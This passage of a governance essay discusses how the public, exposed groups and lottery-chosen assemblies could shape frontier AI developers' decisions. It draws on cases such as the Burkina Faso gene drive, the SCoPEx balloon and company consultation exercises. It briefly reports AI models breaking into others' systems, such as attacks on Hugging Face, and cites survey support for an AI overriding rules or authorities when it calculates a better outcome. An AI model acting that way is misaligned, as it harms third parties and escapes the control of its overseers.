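Participants will still understand the subject only partly, so a developer should limit what it asks them and how much weight it gives their answers. After a few days of study, they can judge how much warning they want, which benefits would make a risk worthwhile and whether a burden falls unfairly on one group. They should not vote on whether a containment system works. If their answers change completely after one more hour of teaching, the developer needs to keep teaching them before it relies on their answers. If an independent adviser can't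 explain to 40 attentive people why a model is safe enough to release, the explanation may be flawed, and the developer should re-examine it before blaming the audience.

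## Who can speak for everyone exposed

A consultation with 40 people leaves out almost everyone the developer's model could harm, however well the developer teaches the participants. Somebody has to choose the 40, and their answers count for other people only if the participants have some claim to represent those people. A developer or regulator that can't ask everyone can turn to elected governments, civil society groups, panels of especially exposed people, mini-publics, or officials whose job is to speak for future generations.

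### Five kinds of representative

An elected government can claim to speak for all its citizens, including those who voted against it. It can also demand documents, fine a company or ban a product, and voters can remove it. But it cannot claim to speak for foreigners, and it may be slow to do what its own citizens want. Wiblin, who presents a podcast for the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, reports in the episode *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. The Democrats made large gains in the November 2026 elections, partly because of AI. Even so, a strong AI law would need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, or 67 there and 290 in the House of Representatives if the president vetoed it. A company could therefore block the law by winning over only 41 senators, or the president and a third of either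 chamber.

Civil society groups appoint themselves. Someone founds an organisation, its board hires the staff, and its donors largely decide whether it survives. A union can claim to speak for its members because they can vote its leaders out. A think tank without members can claim only to speak for a cause, though it may know the subject better than most people it wants to protect. Donors can also have interests of their own. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the largest funders of AI safety work, was an early investor in Anthropic. That doesn't show that the groups he funds are lenient towards the company, but a regulator that consulted only them would be taking a risk. Groups that can afford to attend international meetings also tend to come from rich countries. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, warn that the UN's talks on AI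 could become an annual gathering of "familiar, privileged voices".

To form a panel of especially exposed people, the organiser picks groups in unusual danger, such as staff who run hospital networks, and asks their associations to nominate members. The members can speak for their colleagues and know things that nobody else in the room does. A developer can capture such a panel by inviting only friendly associations, but members can also lose touch with their colleagues without any bad intent. Around 1990, American AIDS activists won seats on the committees that planned drug trials. Many had taught themselves the science, and they persuaded researchers to change how trials worked. They also grew apart from the rest of their movement, and in 1992 some left the protest group ACT UP to found their own organisation. A panel member who learns enough to argue with a developer's engineers may likewise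 stop thinking like the colleagues she represents.

A mini-public is a group of people chosen by lottery to resemble a population. The members learn about a question, deliberate and make a recommendation. They can claim to show roughly what the population would think with the same time and information, but nobody has authorised them to speak for it. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that other citizens therefore have no good reason to defer to them. By the end, the members have learned so much that they no longer think like the people they were supposed to resemble, and those people can't hold them to account. This is a sound objection to letting a mini-public make the decision, but a weaker one to letting it advise.

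Claudia Chwalisz founded DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies. In the interview *47 citizens assemblies*, she says that choosing members by lottery removes many of the incentives that come with elections, such as the incentive to think short-term. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* makes the stronger claim that random selection protects an assembly against capture. Random selection does protect the choice of members, but an interest group could still influence which question they are given and who teaches them about it.

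Governments can also appoint an advocate for people not yet born. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review whether public bodies consider the long-term effects of their decisions. Those bodies must publish a response to the commissioner's recommendations. Future people can't dismiss an advocate who misjudges what they would want, and they might disagree about how much risk to accept to get a cure sooner. In practice, the bigger problem has been that living politicians can abolish the job. Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and did not replace him when his term ended. Hungary had an independent commissioner until 2012, when a new constitution moved the role into the general ombudsman's office.

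### How to choose people by lottery

Ideally, as *Reimagining Democracy for AI* puts it, every person has a roughly equal chance of selection. A single draw from a population register would achieve this if everyone agreed to come. Most people decline, so organisers usually hold two lotteries. A national assembly with 100 seats might proceed as follows:

1. The organisers define the population, for instance every resident aged 16 or over, and send invitations to 10,000 people drawn at random. The letter offers pay, travel and childcare.
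2. About 400 people accept and fill in a short form about their age, sex, region and education, and perhaps their opinion of AI.
3. The organisers set a quota for each characteristic from census figures. This is stratification. If 35% of residents have a degree, graduates get 35 seats.
4. A computer draws 100 of the 400 volunteers at random, subject to all the quotas.

Stratification corrects for some groups volunteering more than others. If 240 of the 400 volunteers are graduates, a plain draw would give graduates about 60 seats instead of 35. With the quota, a graduate who volunteers has a 15% chance of a seat (35 out of 240) and a non-graduate who volunteers has a 41% chance (65 out of 160). Over both lotteries the chances are equal, because about 3,500 of the letters went to graduates and 6,500 to everyone else, so one letter in 100 leads to a seat in each group.

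The correction works only for characteristics that have a quota. The 160 non-graduates who said yes may be more trusting or less busy than the thousands who threw the letter away. Organisers can add a quota for opinions about AI, but each new quota makes it harder to satisfy the others. In a 2021 article in *Nature*, Bailey Flanigan and colleagues showed that a widely used method of filling quotas could give some volunteers almost no chance of selection. They designed an alternative that makes the chances as equal as the quotas permit.

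No register lists everyone in the world, so the organisers of a 2021 global assembly on climate change started from locations. A computer picked 100 points on the map, with densely populated places more likely to be chosen. A local organisation near each point recruited several candidates, and a final lottery chose one from each place so that the 100 members matched the world's population by age, sex and education. The method reached people with no internet connection or formal schooling, but anyone the local organisations didn't approach had no chance of being selected.

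### Whom a lottery misses

If a minority makes up a share *q* of the population, the chance that a random group of *n* people contains none of its members is *(1 − q)ⁿ*. For a minority of 1% and a group of 100, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%.

| Minority's share of the population | Chance that 100 random people include none | Group size needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | practically zero | 29 |
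| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 29,956 |

In a group of 100, a quota can guarantee one seat to a minority of 1%, but a minority of 0.1% has a fair quota of only a tenth of a seat. One seat may also be too few, because a lone member can be shy, ill or unusual. Without a quota, the group has only an 8% chance of including at least three people from a minority of 1%.

At world scale, whole countries are small minorities. Australians are about a third of 1% of humanity, so a global assembly of 100 people chosen purely at random would have a 72% chance of including none of them. The Saami, an Indigenous people of northern Europe, number roughly 80,000. Even an assembly of 1,000 would have a 99% chance of including no Saami.

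Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that AI tools can extend deliberation from tens or hundreds of people to tens of thousands by summarising many small discussions. With 30,000 participants, a group that makes up one in 10,000 of the population would probably have a member present. But that member would be in only one of thousands of small discussions, and nearly all the other participants would learn the member's view only if the software included it in a summary.

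Targeted recruitment is needed when a group is too small for the lottery to supply and its members face a different danger or know something that could change the recommendation. Both are true of the people who maintain software registries. A random group might never think to ask how quickly a registry can remove a malicious package. An assembly doesn't need to recruit people born on 1 January, though they are only 0.27% of the population, because their birthday doesn't affect the danger they face or what they know.

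Reserving seats means the assembly no longer resembles the population. If people who run hospital networks are 0.1% of the population, reserving ten of the 100 seats for them gives them 100 times their proportional share of the votes. If the other 90 members vote 46 to 44 against releasing a model early, and all ten network staff vote for it because they want to use it for defence, the assembly approves the release by 54 to 46. A developer could then announce that a representative assembly was in favour when most of the randomly chosen members were against. Even with no reserved seats, a 54% majority would mean little, because the sampling error in a random group of 100 is about ten points either way. That is one reason to look for much larger majorities, as DemocracyNext's *AI governance* recommends.

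Organisers can reduce the damage by publishing the two votes separately. They can also put the exposed people on a separate panel that gives evidence to the mini-public. This keeps the lottery representative but denies a vote to the people with the most at stake. For frontier AI, it is probably better to divide the work by question. Hospital and registry staff should advise directly on how developers contain their tests and whom they warn, while a mini-public considers how much risk the benefits are worth.

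### A global assembly on the pace of AI

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang propose a citizens' assembly that would represent all of humanity. Landemore is a political theorist at Yale, and Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister. They begin with the problem that AI companies and governments say they can't slow down alone. They compare the race to a stag hunt in game theory, where hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Every hunter would prefer the stag, but one who expects the others to leave will settle for a hare.

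Suppose that slowing down together is worth 4 to each of two governments, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down while the other races is worth 0. A government then does better to slow down if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is above 75%. Good enough evidence that its rival will slow down is therefore sufficient, without anyone forcing it. Landemore and Tang conclude that the participants need verification and a witness they all believe. They propose an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

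This depends on the payoffs. If a government thinks that winning the race alone is worth 5, it will race even when it is certain its rival has slowed down, so reassurance from a witness won't change its decision. Some officials in Washington and Beijing may well see the race this way. An assembly could still put public pressure on them, but that is a different mechanism from reassurance in the stag hunt.

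Verification is also incomplete. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluation organisations on 16 November, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fall short of the promise. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. An assembly of laypeople would depend on reports like these to know whether anyone had slowed down.

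In an interview with a Japanese broadcaster, published as SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang says that safe uses of AI such as translation should keep accelerating and that computing power meant for poorly understood systems should go to safe areas instead. The assembly would then need to decide which systems are safe and which are poorly understood, which is partly a technical question.

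A month earlier, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* had explained how to build up to a global assembly. Her plan has three tiers, so that it produces something even if time is short. First, AI companies would use their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and what it should never do, and models would combine the answers into a draft within months. People would then discuss and correct the draft together online, with AI facilitators. Finally, countries would hold local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, and send the results to a global assembly, which could approve, amend or replace the draft. The UN would convene the global assembly so that the companies did not own the process. The assembly's text would have moral force, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but would not be legally binding like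 a treaty.

Landemore concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy. She also cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which found that AI models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in the countries it compared, and that the models flatten moral differences. As evidence that the first tier is feasible, she notes that Anthropic interviewed nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries in a single week. But all were users of its Claude models. A consultation by chatbot would miss the more than two billion people who are still offline and everyone who avoids chatbots, so it would reach the industry's customers far more easily than its third parties. The last tier matters most for people exposed to a risk they did not choose, but it is also the slowest.

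### A council of 100 Americans

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, proposes a smaller scheme that a single government could set up. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), he calls for 100 randomly selected Americans to choose constitutions for AI models. A constitution is a document setting out the values and rules that a developer trains its model to follow.

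Members of the council would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three constitutions but not write any. AI companies, research organisations and universities could submit candidate constitutions, as could members of the public with 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would check the candidates for gaps and risks and test how models trained on them behave. Companies could ignore the council, but only models that followed one of the three constitutions would qualify for federal contracts. Frazier expects few companies to give up that business and other large customers to start wanting the same standard.

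The enforcement is the cleverest part of the plan, because the government needs no new power over companies that don't want its money. The plan is weaker on who briefs the council and which options it considers. Experts from government and industry would prepare the briefing, and companies would supply many of the candidate options, so the council could end up choosing between three versions of what the industry already does. Two-year terms also give lobbyists known members to approach and plenty of time to do it, unlike an assembly that meets for a few weekends.

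Frazier's council would help third parties only a little. It could favour a constitution that forbids models from entering strangers' computers. But it would have no say in whether a company tests a model without safeguards, and an unsold research prototype, such as one of the models that attacked Hugging Face, would never need to qualify for a contract. Foreigners would not be eligible for the council, though many of the models' users and victims will be foreign.

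### What has met so far

Neither the global assembly on the pace of AI nor Frazier's council has met. The idea of using lotteries in AI policy dates back to at least June 2023, when Landemore, Sorota and Tang argued for it in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*.

The Citizens' Track on AI is further along, though it is a campaign and not a UN body. It aims to make local assemblies and global deliberation part of international AI governance. The obvious place for this is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) explains that the Dialogue is meant to turn the findings of a UN panel of 40 researchers into guidance for governments. The campaign launched a white paper in July and then published recommendations for the next Dialogue. In September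 it held workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies.

Its interim secretariat is the British organisation Connected by Data, whose *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) had earlier described a possible distributed version in which local partners hold discussions within a common framework and a global report combines the results. This can reach villages that a lottery of 100 people would almost certainly miss. But communities would take part because someone there wanted to, so the participants would not be a representative sample of the world's population.

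Several assemblies on AI have met or are under way at a smaller scale. In early 2024, 60 people selected by lottery discussed AI over three weekends in Belgium, which then held the presidency of the EU's Council. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) lists American efforts, including a civic assembly in Snohomish and panels in Utah. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes the permanent Global Citizens' Assembly, which was starting with climate change, not AI. Organisers therefore know how to select an assembly by lottery, even a global one, but they have not yet held one on whether a company should train a more dangerous model.

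### The case for leaving it to governments

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks these efforts are mostly misdirected. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), he gives five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI. He writes about AI in general, so some of the objections apply to frontier risks better than others.

He argues that the demand for participation rests on weak grounds, because most uses of AI don't need democratic legitimation the way political power does. His argument is convincing for a company that recommends films, but less so for one that exposes strangers to a danger they can't avoid. Those strangers have no vote in the company's decisions, though they are subject to them much as they are to a government's.

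He also argues that participation is redundant because AI already falls under laws, regulators and courts. A bank that uses AI to judge loan applications still has to obey lending law. Participation would duplicate much less for frontier models, since the main rules don't require developers to consult anyone who is exposed.

His third objection is that participation takes time and money, which leads to injustice. People with long working hours or children to look after are least able to attend. Pay and a lottery reduce this problem, but they don't solve it for a hospital association that receives 20 consultations a year.

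Himmelreich also calls participation morally short-sighted. People may overlook problems that don't affect them, and a council of Americans could choose a constitution that serves American users at everyone else's expense. Elected politicians have the same weakness, which is a reason to include foreigners and advocates for future people in whichever body decides. Finally, he doubts that participation is the right response to the injustices that motivate it. He is right that no assembly can give a poor country better hospitals, but members from that country could tell a developer that hospitals there would take months to recover from an attack.

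Himmelreich proposes instead to make the executive and administrative parts of government more democratic. That fits a common argument that legislatures and regulators are the proper channel for public opinion. Legislators can weigh AI against defence and health, raise taxes to pay for their choices, and be voted out if they get them wrong, whereas 100 people chosen by lottery disband without answering to voters. This is a strong argument for letting legislatures decide, but they can still consult people first. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests two jobs that suit an assembly and would help officials: setting limits in advance on what they may do in an emergency, and judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately.

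For countries with a capable regulator, Himmelreich is probably right that improving it should come first. But that would do little for people abroad, because the regulator doesn't answer to them.

### Mosquitoes in Burkina Faso

Researchers have faced this problem before, when they asked a local community about a technology that could spread far beyond it. A gene drive is a genetic change that an animal passes on to nearly all its offspring instead of about half, so it can spread through a wild population. Malaria kills roughly 16,000 people a year in Burkina Faso. Target Malaria, a research consortium led from Imperial College London, hopes to use a gene drive against the mosquitoes that carry the disease, and those mosquitoes would cross into neighboring countries.

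The researchers started with mosquitoes that had no gene drive. In July 2019, with a permit from the national biosafety agency, they released about 6,400 genetically modified sterile males in the village of Bana. They had asked individual householders for consent to collect mosquitoes in their homes, but they sought the whole village's agreement to the release because the mosquitoes could fly anywhere in the village and no household could opt out. ETC Group, which campaigns against the technology, published interviews with local people who said that nobody had properly informed them.

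Bana's agreement fit this test reasonably well, since sterile males die within weeks and leave no descendants. It could not have covered a gene-drive mosquito, which might spread across West Africa. In 2018, the parties to the UN's Convention on Biological Diversity called for researchers to seek the consent or approval of potentially affected Indigenous peoples and local communities before such a release, where appropriate. Those communities could include thousands of villages in a dozen countries.

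In August 2025, the project released another modified strain without a gene drive, again with official permission. Within days the authorities sealed its insect laboratories, and on 22 August the government ordered the project to stop all activities in the country. Opponents had campaigned against it as a foreign experiment on Africans.

The village of Bana could have refused the first release on its residents' behalf, but its agreement could not keep the project going once the national government objected. That government, which took power in a military coup in 2022, stopped the work on behalf of a nation that had not elected it. People in Mali and Ghana had no say in either decision, although a gene drive might one day have spread to them and saved some of their children from malaria.

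### A balloon in northern Sweden

SCoPEx was a Harvard project to study whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The researchers wanted to eventually release up to two kilograms of chalk-like dust from a balloon and measure what happened to it. They planned the first flight for June 2021 from a space centre near Kiruna, in northern Sweden, to test the balloon and its instruments without releasing anything.

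In February 2021, the Saami Council and three Swedish environmental groups asked for the flight to be cancelled. The council is a non-governmental organisation whose members are Saami associations in Finland, Norway, Russia and Sweden. Nobody had consulted it, although the flight would start from the Saami homeland. It objected mainly to the technology, which could affect the whole world and give governments an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. It also complained that nearly everyone on the project's Harvard-appointed advisory committee was American.

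At the end of March, that committee recommended postponing the flight until the researchers had talked to people in Sweden. The Swedish Space Corporation, the state-owned company that was due to launch the balloon, withdrew. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

The Saami Council had no legal veto. Its objection worked because the launch company, which could refuse to fly, and the researchers, who had chosen to follow their committee's advice, both listened. The council could speak with authority about Saami land, although Sweden's Saami also have their own elected parliament. It had no more authority than Harvard to speak for the rest of the world. The flight was about as dangerous as an ordinary weather balloon, so the objection made sense only as an attempt to stop the first step towards something much larger.

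A hospital association consulted about one hacking test would be in a similar position. It could refuse on behalf of its own networks and warn about where the research was leading, but it could not refuse or agree on behalf of everyone a later model might harm or help. In the Swedish case, nobody asked farmers in Chad or Bangladesh about planning the flight or cancelling it, even though they may have more to gain or lose from a cooler planet than anyone in Kiruna or at Harvard.

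## How public input changes a developer's or regulator's decision

The Saami Council's objection stopped the Swedish balloon flight only because others chose to act on it. An AI developer could receive an equally clear objection and carry on. Whether it may do so depends on rules that must be set before the consultation begins. The weakest rules only require the developer to publish what people told it, and the strongest let those people stop the project.

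### From publication to a veto

A developer that has to publish the answers it received in a consultation risks embarrassment if it ignores them, because journalists, customers and its own staff can compare the answers with what it went on to do. A regulator or a state's lawyers could enforce this duty. California's attorney general can already seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, and legislators could add consultation results to the documents that law covers. But a company could fully meet the duty by publishing every objection, even if no manager read them.

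A duty to reply with reasons means somebody has to read the objections. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, cannot change aviation rules. When it sends the transport secretary a recommendation, the secretary has 90 days to answer and must explain any refusal. American courts hold regulators to a similar duty, and can overturn a new rule if the agency ignored important comments on it. Courts do not review a private company's decisions this way, so people exposed to AI risk would need a new law or a contract to hold a developer to the same duty. Even then, judges would mostly check whether the reply dealt with the main objections rather than whether the decision was wise.

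Under a presumption, the public's answer takes effect unless a named person overrides it. British ministers face a similar rule when they spend public money. If the senior civil servant responsible for a department's accounts objects that a plan is poor value, the minister can go ahead only by signing a written direction, which the government normally publishes. A similar rule could require a developer's chief executive to sign any refusal to follow a consultation. After an accident, the signature would show who had known about the objection. The company's board could enforce this rule but could also abolish it, so a regulator would be a more reliable enforcer.

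To share a decision, both sides need votes and a way to break a deadlock. German employers need the agreement of a works council elected by employees before they introduce software that can monitor staff. If the two sides can't agree, a committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. The council can go to court if the employer ignores it. People exposed to frontier AI have nothing comparable. Anthropic has a trust whose members own no shares in the company and appoint directors to its board, but the trustees choose their own successors and don't answer to any hospital or software registry.

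A veto lets one party stop a project, although a higher authority can sometimes overrule it. In 2002, the governor of Nevada used a federal law to veto a national nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain. The same law let Congress overrule him by simple majorities, which it did that summer. A veto over an AI developer would need a court or regulator willing to order the company to stop. Owners of computer systems already have a veto over deliberate tests of their defences. Giving a veto to everyone exposed would amount to requiring unanimous consent, so any one person could stop the project.

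### Two promises by governments

Governments can also bind themselves politically. South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, had campaigned on scrapping two partly built reactors, but he promised to respect whatever a citizens' panel decided about them in 2017. The panel chose to finish the reactors, and construction resumed the same month.

Emmanuel Macron only partly kept his promise to the French climate convention. In 2019 his government brought together 150 people, chosen by lottery, to propose ways of cutting France's greenhouse gas emissions. He said their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. They made 149 proposals. Macron rejected three immediately, and his government later weakened or delayed many others. In early 2021, the members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

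The Korean promise was easier to keep because the panel had one question with two possible answers, and the government could carry out either. The French members made so many proposals that Macron could claim to have accepted nearly all of them while the members thought he had broken his word. A developer that wants people to believe its promise should ask about a decision it controls and announce beforehand what it will do for each answer.

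### What AI companies have asked the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, asked American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The rules would form a constitution for training a model. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, report that 1,002 participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. That is about 38 votes per person, but the published average is 34, which matches the number of votes per statement.

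Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. For each statement, the researchers estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. If everyone in one group agrees but only half of the other does, the score is 0.5, even if the first group is nine times larger, so that 95% of all participants agree. This stops a large group from outvoting a small one, as long as the small group's members vote alike often enough for the software to group them together.

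The researchers chose the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. They then trained a small model on each constitution. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the publicly guided one was less biased on all nine social characteristics tested. Both were research models, but Anthropic later took a principle on disability rights from the exercise and added it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution, which it treats as the "final authority" on how Claude should behave. According to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped to write it.

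Moderators removed about three-quarters of the participants' statements before the researchers chose among them. Many were duplicates, insults or nonsense, but the moderators also removed statements about the product's capabilities and statements that could not be implemented by training on a constitution. One of these proposed keeping AI away from people with criminal records and limiting its use for crime. That may be a bad proposal, but it concerned who gets access to the model, which matters more to third parties than how polite a chatbot is. The scoring method would also be a poor way to set a risk limit, because people disagree about how much risk to accept, and a method that keeps only what both groups support could easily drop every specific limit.

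OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise with just over 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each participant read five to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that this figure depends partly on how the model interpreted the document.

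Where people disagreed, OpenAI's researchers and an AI model drafted changes, which the company then reviewed internally. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces one change that OpenAI adopted, which clarified that the models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the party or politician, provided the content doesn't exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups to manipulate them. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to its audience, but OpenAI refused because of the danger of targeting individuals on a large scale. It postponed another popular proposal, to allow erotica for consenting adults, until it had better safeguards.

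OpenAI's refusal on political content is a good argument against making every public answer binding. Participants judged single replies, much as a user would, without considering what would happen if millions of people made the same request. The refusal probably protected third parties, the voters who would have received the tailored messages. A binding vote would have prevented it, whereas a presumption that the company could override by publishing its reasons would have allowed it. But OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to the participants, so they could not say whether its reasons persuaded them.

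Meta has held the longest series of public forums. It lists two in 2022, on climate misinformation and on harassment in virtual worlds, and three since then on AI, with 1,545 people in 2023, 887 in 2024 and 503 in 2025. The AI forums covered which principles should guide a chatbot's dealings with users, how agents should personalise their help, and where users find agents valuable.

After the 2024 forum, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* promised more disclosure of how Meta was using the results, and calls to inform past participants. Meta's overview, updated in March 2026, gives one example of a changed product, "mute assist", which automatically detects speech in public virtual worlds. It came from the forum on harassment, not AI, which had more than 6,300 participants from 32 countries.

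These exercises asked how a model should behave in use, not how much catastrophic risk people would accept or whether the company should release a model. The Collective Intelligence Project's own international surveys come a little closer to those questions. Its *Democracy and AI* reports that 28% of participants thought an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome. That result is relevant to loss of control, but it doesn't show how much risk of it people would accept. The project says that Meta, Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes used its findings to shape their evaluation plans, but it doesn't name a test that changed.

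### Customers first

*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) examines whether ordinary AI companies do any better. The researchers first read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, none of them private companies. Of these organisations, 26 recommended participation as a way to shift some power over decisions to affected communities, and 22 expected it to help developers anticipate risks.

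In a survey of 130 people who work on AI, and interviews with ten of them, most companies seemed to involve outsiders for commercial reasons. The most common reason, given by 58%, was to understand the needs of the people involved, who were mainly customers and users. Only 11% wanted to give people affected by the system some control over it.

In the survey, 32% of respondents said their system affected non-users, but only 11% had involved them. Similarly, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public. Companies were not significantly more likely to involve a group when their system affected it, but so few respondents had involved these groups that the survey could have missed a modest difference.

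Companies also tended to consult outsiders late, after choosing the product's purpose. The usual methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%). None of the interviewees described choosing the purpose together with users or affected non-users. Eight of the ten said what they learned from outsiders could conflict with commercial interests. One had found serious risks to a vulnerable group and described management's attitude as "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit".

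The respondents were mostly men in Britain, and 99 of the 130 came from a website that pays research participants. They worked on many kinds of AI, so the percentages are a poor guide to the few companies that build frontier models. The recruitment notices mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who favour it, so such involvement may be even rarer elsewhere.

The study also suggests that legal requirements would change companies' behaviour. The 28% who involved people to meet a legal requirement ranked it, on average, as their second most important reason. Kallina and colleagues therefore want the law to require companies to report, at the start of development, how they agreed on a system's purpose with affected communities. For a frontier developer, that would mean reporting before the training run.

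### Participation as public relations

In their 2020 essay *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing". A company can collect people's ideas or labour and use their presence to make its product look legitimate, while keeping every decision for itself. The researchers distinguish this kind of consultation from participation as justice, which requires lasting relationships and a real shift of power.

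The AI companies' exercises seem to have been more than publicity, since OpenAI released its data and Anthropic described its mistakes in some detail, including an early test model that answered "hey" by apologising for its inappropriate and harmful previous replies. But the only changes these exercises are known to have produced are a principle on disability, some clearer wording about politics and a tool for virtual worlds. None seems to have required a company to give up much. Sloane's charge would be much weaker if a company could show that it had delayed a release or turned away a customer because of what outsiders told it.

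The *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and SocietyInside, sets out conditions for telling a meaningful exercise from an empty one. More than 300 people and groups contributed to it. The exercise must have a shared purpose, serving the interests of the people affected, or of the public, as well as the organiser's. The process must be fair and inclusive, and the organiser must tell people in advance which decisions the process cannot change. People's involvement must then visibly affect the decision or how the organisation governs its product, and if other priorities take precedence, the organiser should admit it.

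In 2023 and 2024, ECNL tried out the framework with Discord, a chat platform that was building models to detect abuse and harassment, especially of teenagers. Discord's chief legal officer supported the work, and ECNL could talk directly to the engineers as well as the policy staff. ECNL considers this essential to the pilot's success. It is judging its own project, but its view makes sense because policy staff may agree with an objection and still be unable to change the model themselves.

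The framework assumes that an organisation already wants to consult people, so it is much less useful to a hospital that a developer would rather not hear from.

### Why developers set limits

Commercial secrecy is one respectable reason for developers to keep some decisions to themselves. If outsiders learn what an unreleased model can do and when it will be ready, rivals could change their plans and investors could trade on the news. Bankers and lawyers handle such information under confidentiality agreements and trading bans, and panel members could accept the same terms. But a hospital manager on the panel who signs such an agreement can't ask colleagues what they think, which weakens her claim to speak for them, so a company should keep as little secret as possible.

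Security concerns can also justify withholding some details from the public. If a developer published its schedule of hacking tests, criminals would know when defenders might mistake a real attack for a test. A list of hospitals that could not cope without their computers would be even more useful to them. Developers therefore have reason to share dates and names privately, but they can still ask publicly how much warning hospitals need.

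Speed is a weaker reason for not consulting people if the consultation takes place before the model exists. Competition is a stronger reason, because a developer that accepts costly conditions alone may lose customers to its rivals. Developers can't always solve this by agreeing on conditions among themselves, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. But a regulator can impose the same conditions on all of them, so competition is a better argument for common rules than for leaving people out.

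### Protection for people who cannot refuse

Most people exposed to frontier AI will never have a veto, and a developer may reject their advice for reasons that turn out to be wrong. If a hospital advises against a test that goes ahead anyway, it still needs someone to warn it, and if it loses its records, it needs a way to complain and someone to compensate it.

Prompt notice limits the damage, since staff can replace stolen passwords only once they know about the theft. Developers should warn the system's owner as well as the government. Consultation can also produce an agreed list of emergency contacts, which might have kept OpenAI's warning to Services Australia from sitting unread in an inbox for public tips.

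A complaints procedure is for cases where the developer doesn't think it has done anything wrong. Investigators need access to the company's logs, because a victim usually can't show which model broke in or why. They should also be able to order the company to pause a test while they investigate. Someone outside the company should make the final decision, so that the company can't overrule the investigators. IFC's board, for example, was able to reject the findings of IFC's own ombudsman on the Cambodian loans.

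Liability gives a developer a financial reason to be careful, whether or not anybody has objected. Under negligence law, the victim has to prove that the company was careless, while strict liability requires proof only that the company's model caused the harm. A 1972 treaty makes states that launch satellites strictly liable for damage on the ground. In 1978, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. The Canadians living there had no say in the launch, but their government knew which state was responsible and claimed about C$6 million. The Soviet Union eventually paid half.

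The threat of liability works only on a company that can pay. Suppose a test has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $500 million of damage, and that better containment would remove the risk for $300,000. The expected damage is $500,000, so a large company that would have to pay in full saves money by buying the containment. A start-up with assets of $100 million can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $100,000, and it saves money by taking the risk. Compulsory insurance would correct this if the cover matched the possible damage and the insurer charged careless companies more.

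Some victims will never find out which company's model harmed them. The United States has a fund for people injured by vaccines, financed by a 75-cent tax on each dose for every disease the vaccine prevents. Claimants have to connect the injury to the vaccine but don't have to show the manufacturer was at fault. A small levy on large training runs could pay for a similar fund for victims of AI attacks that nobody could trace.

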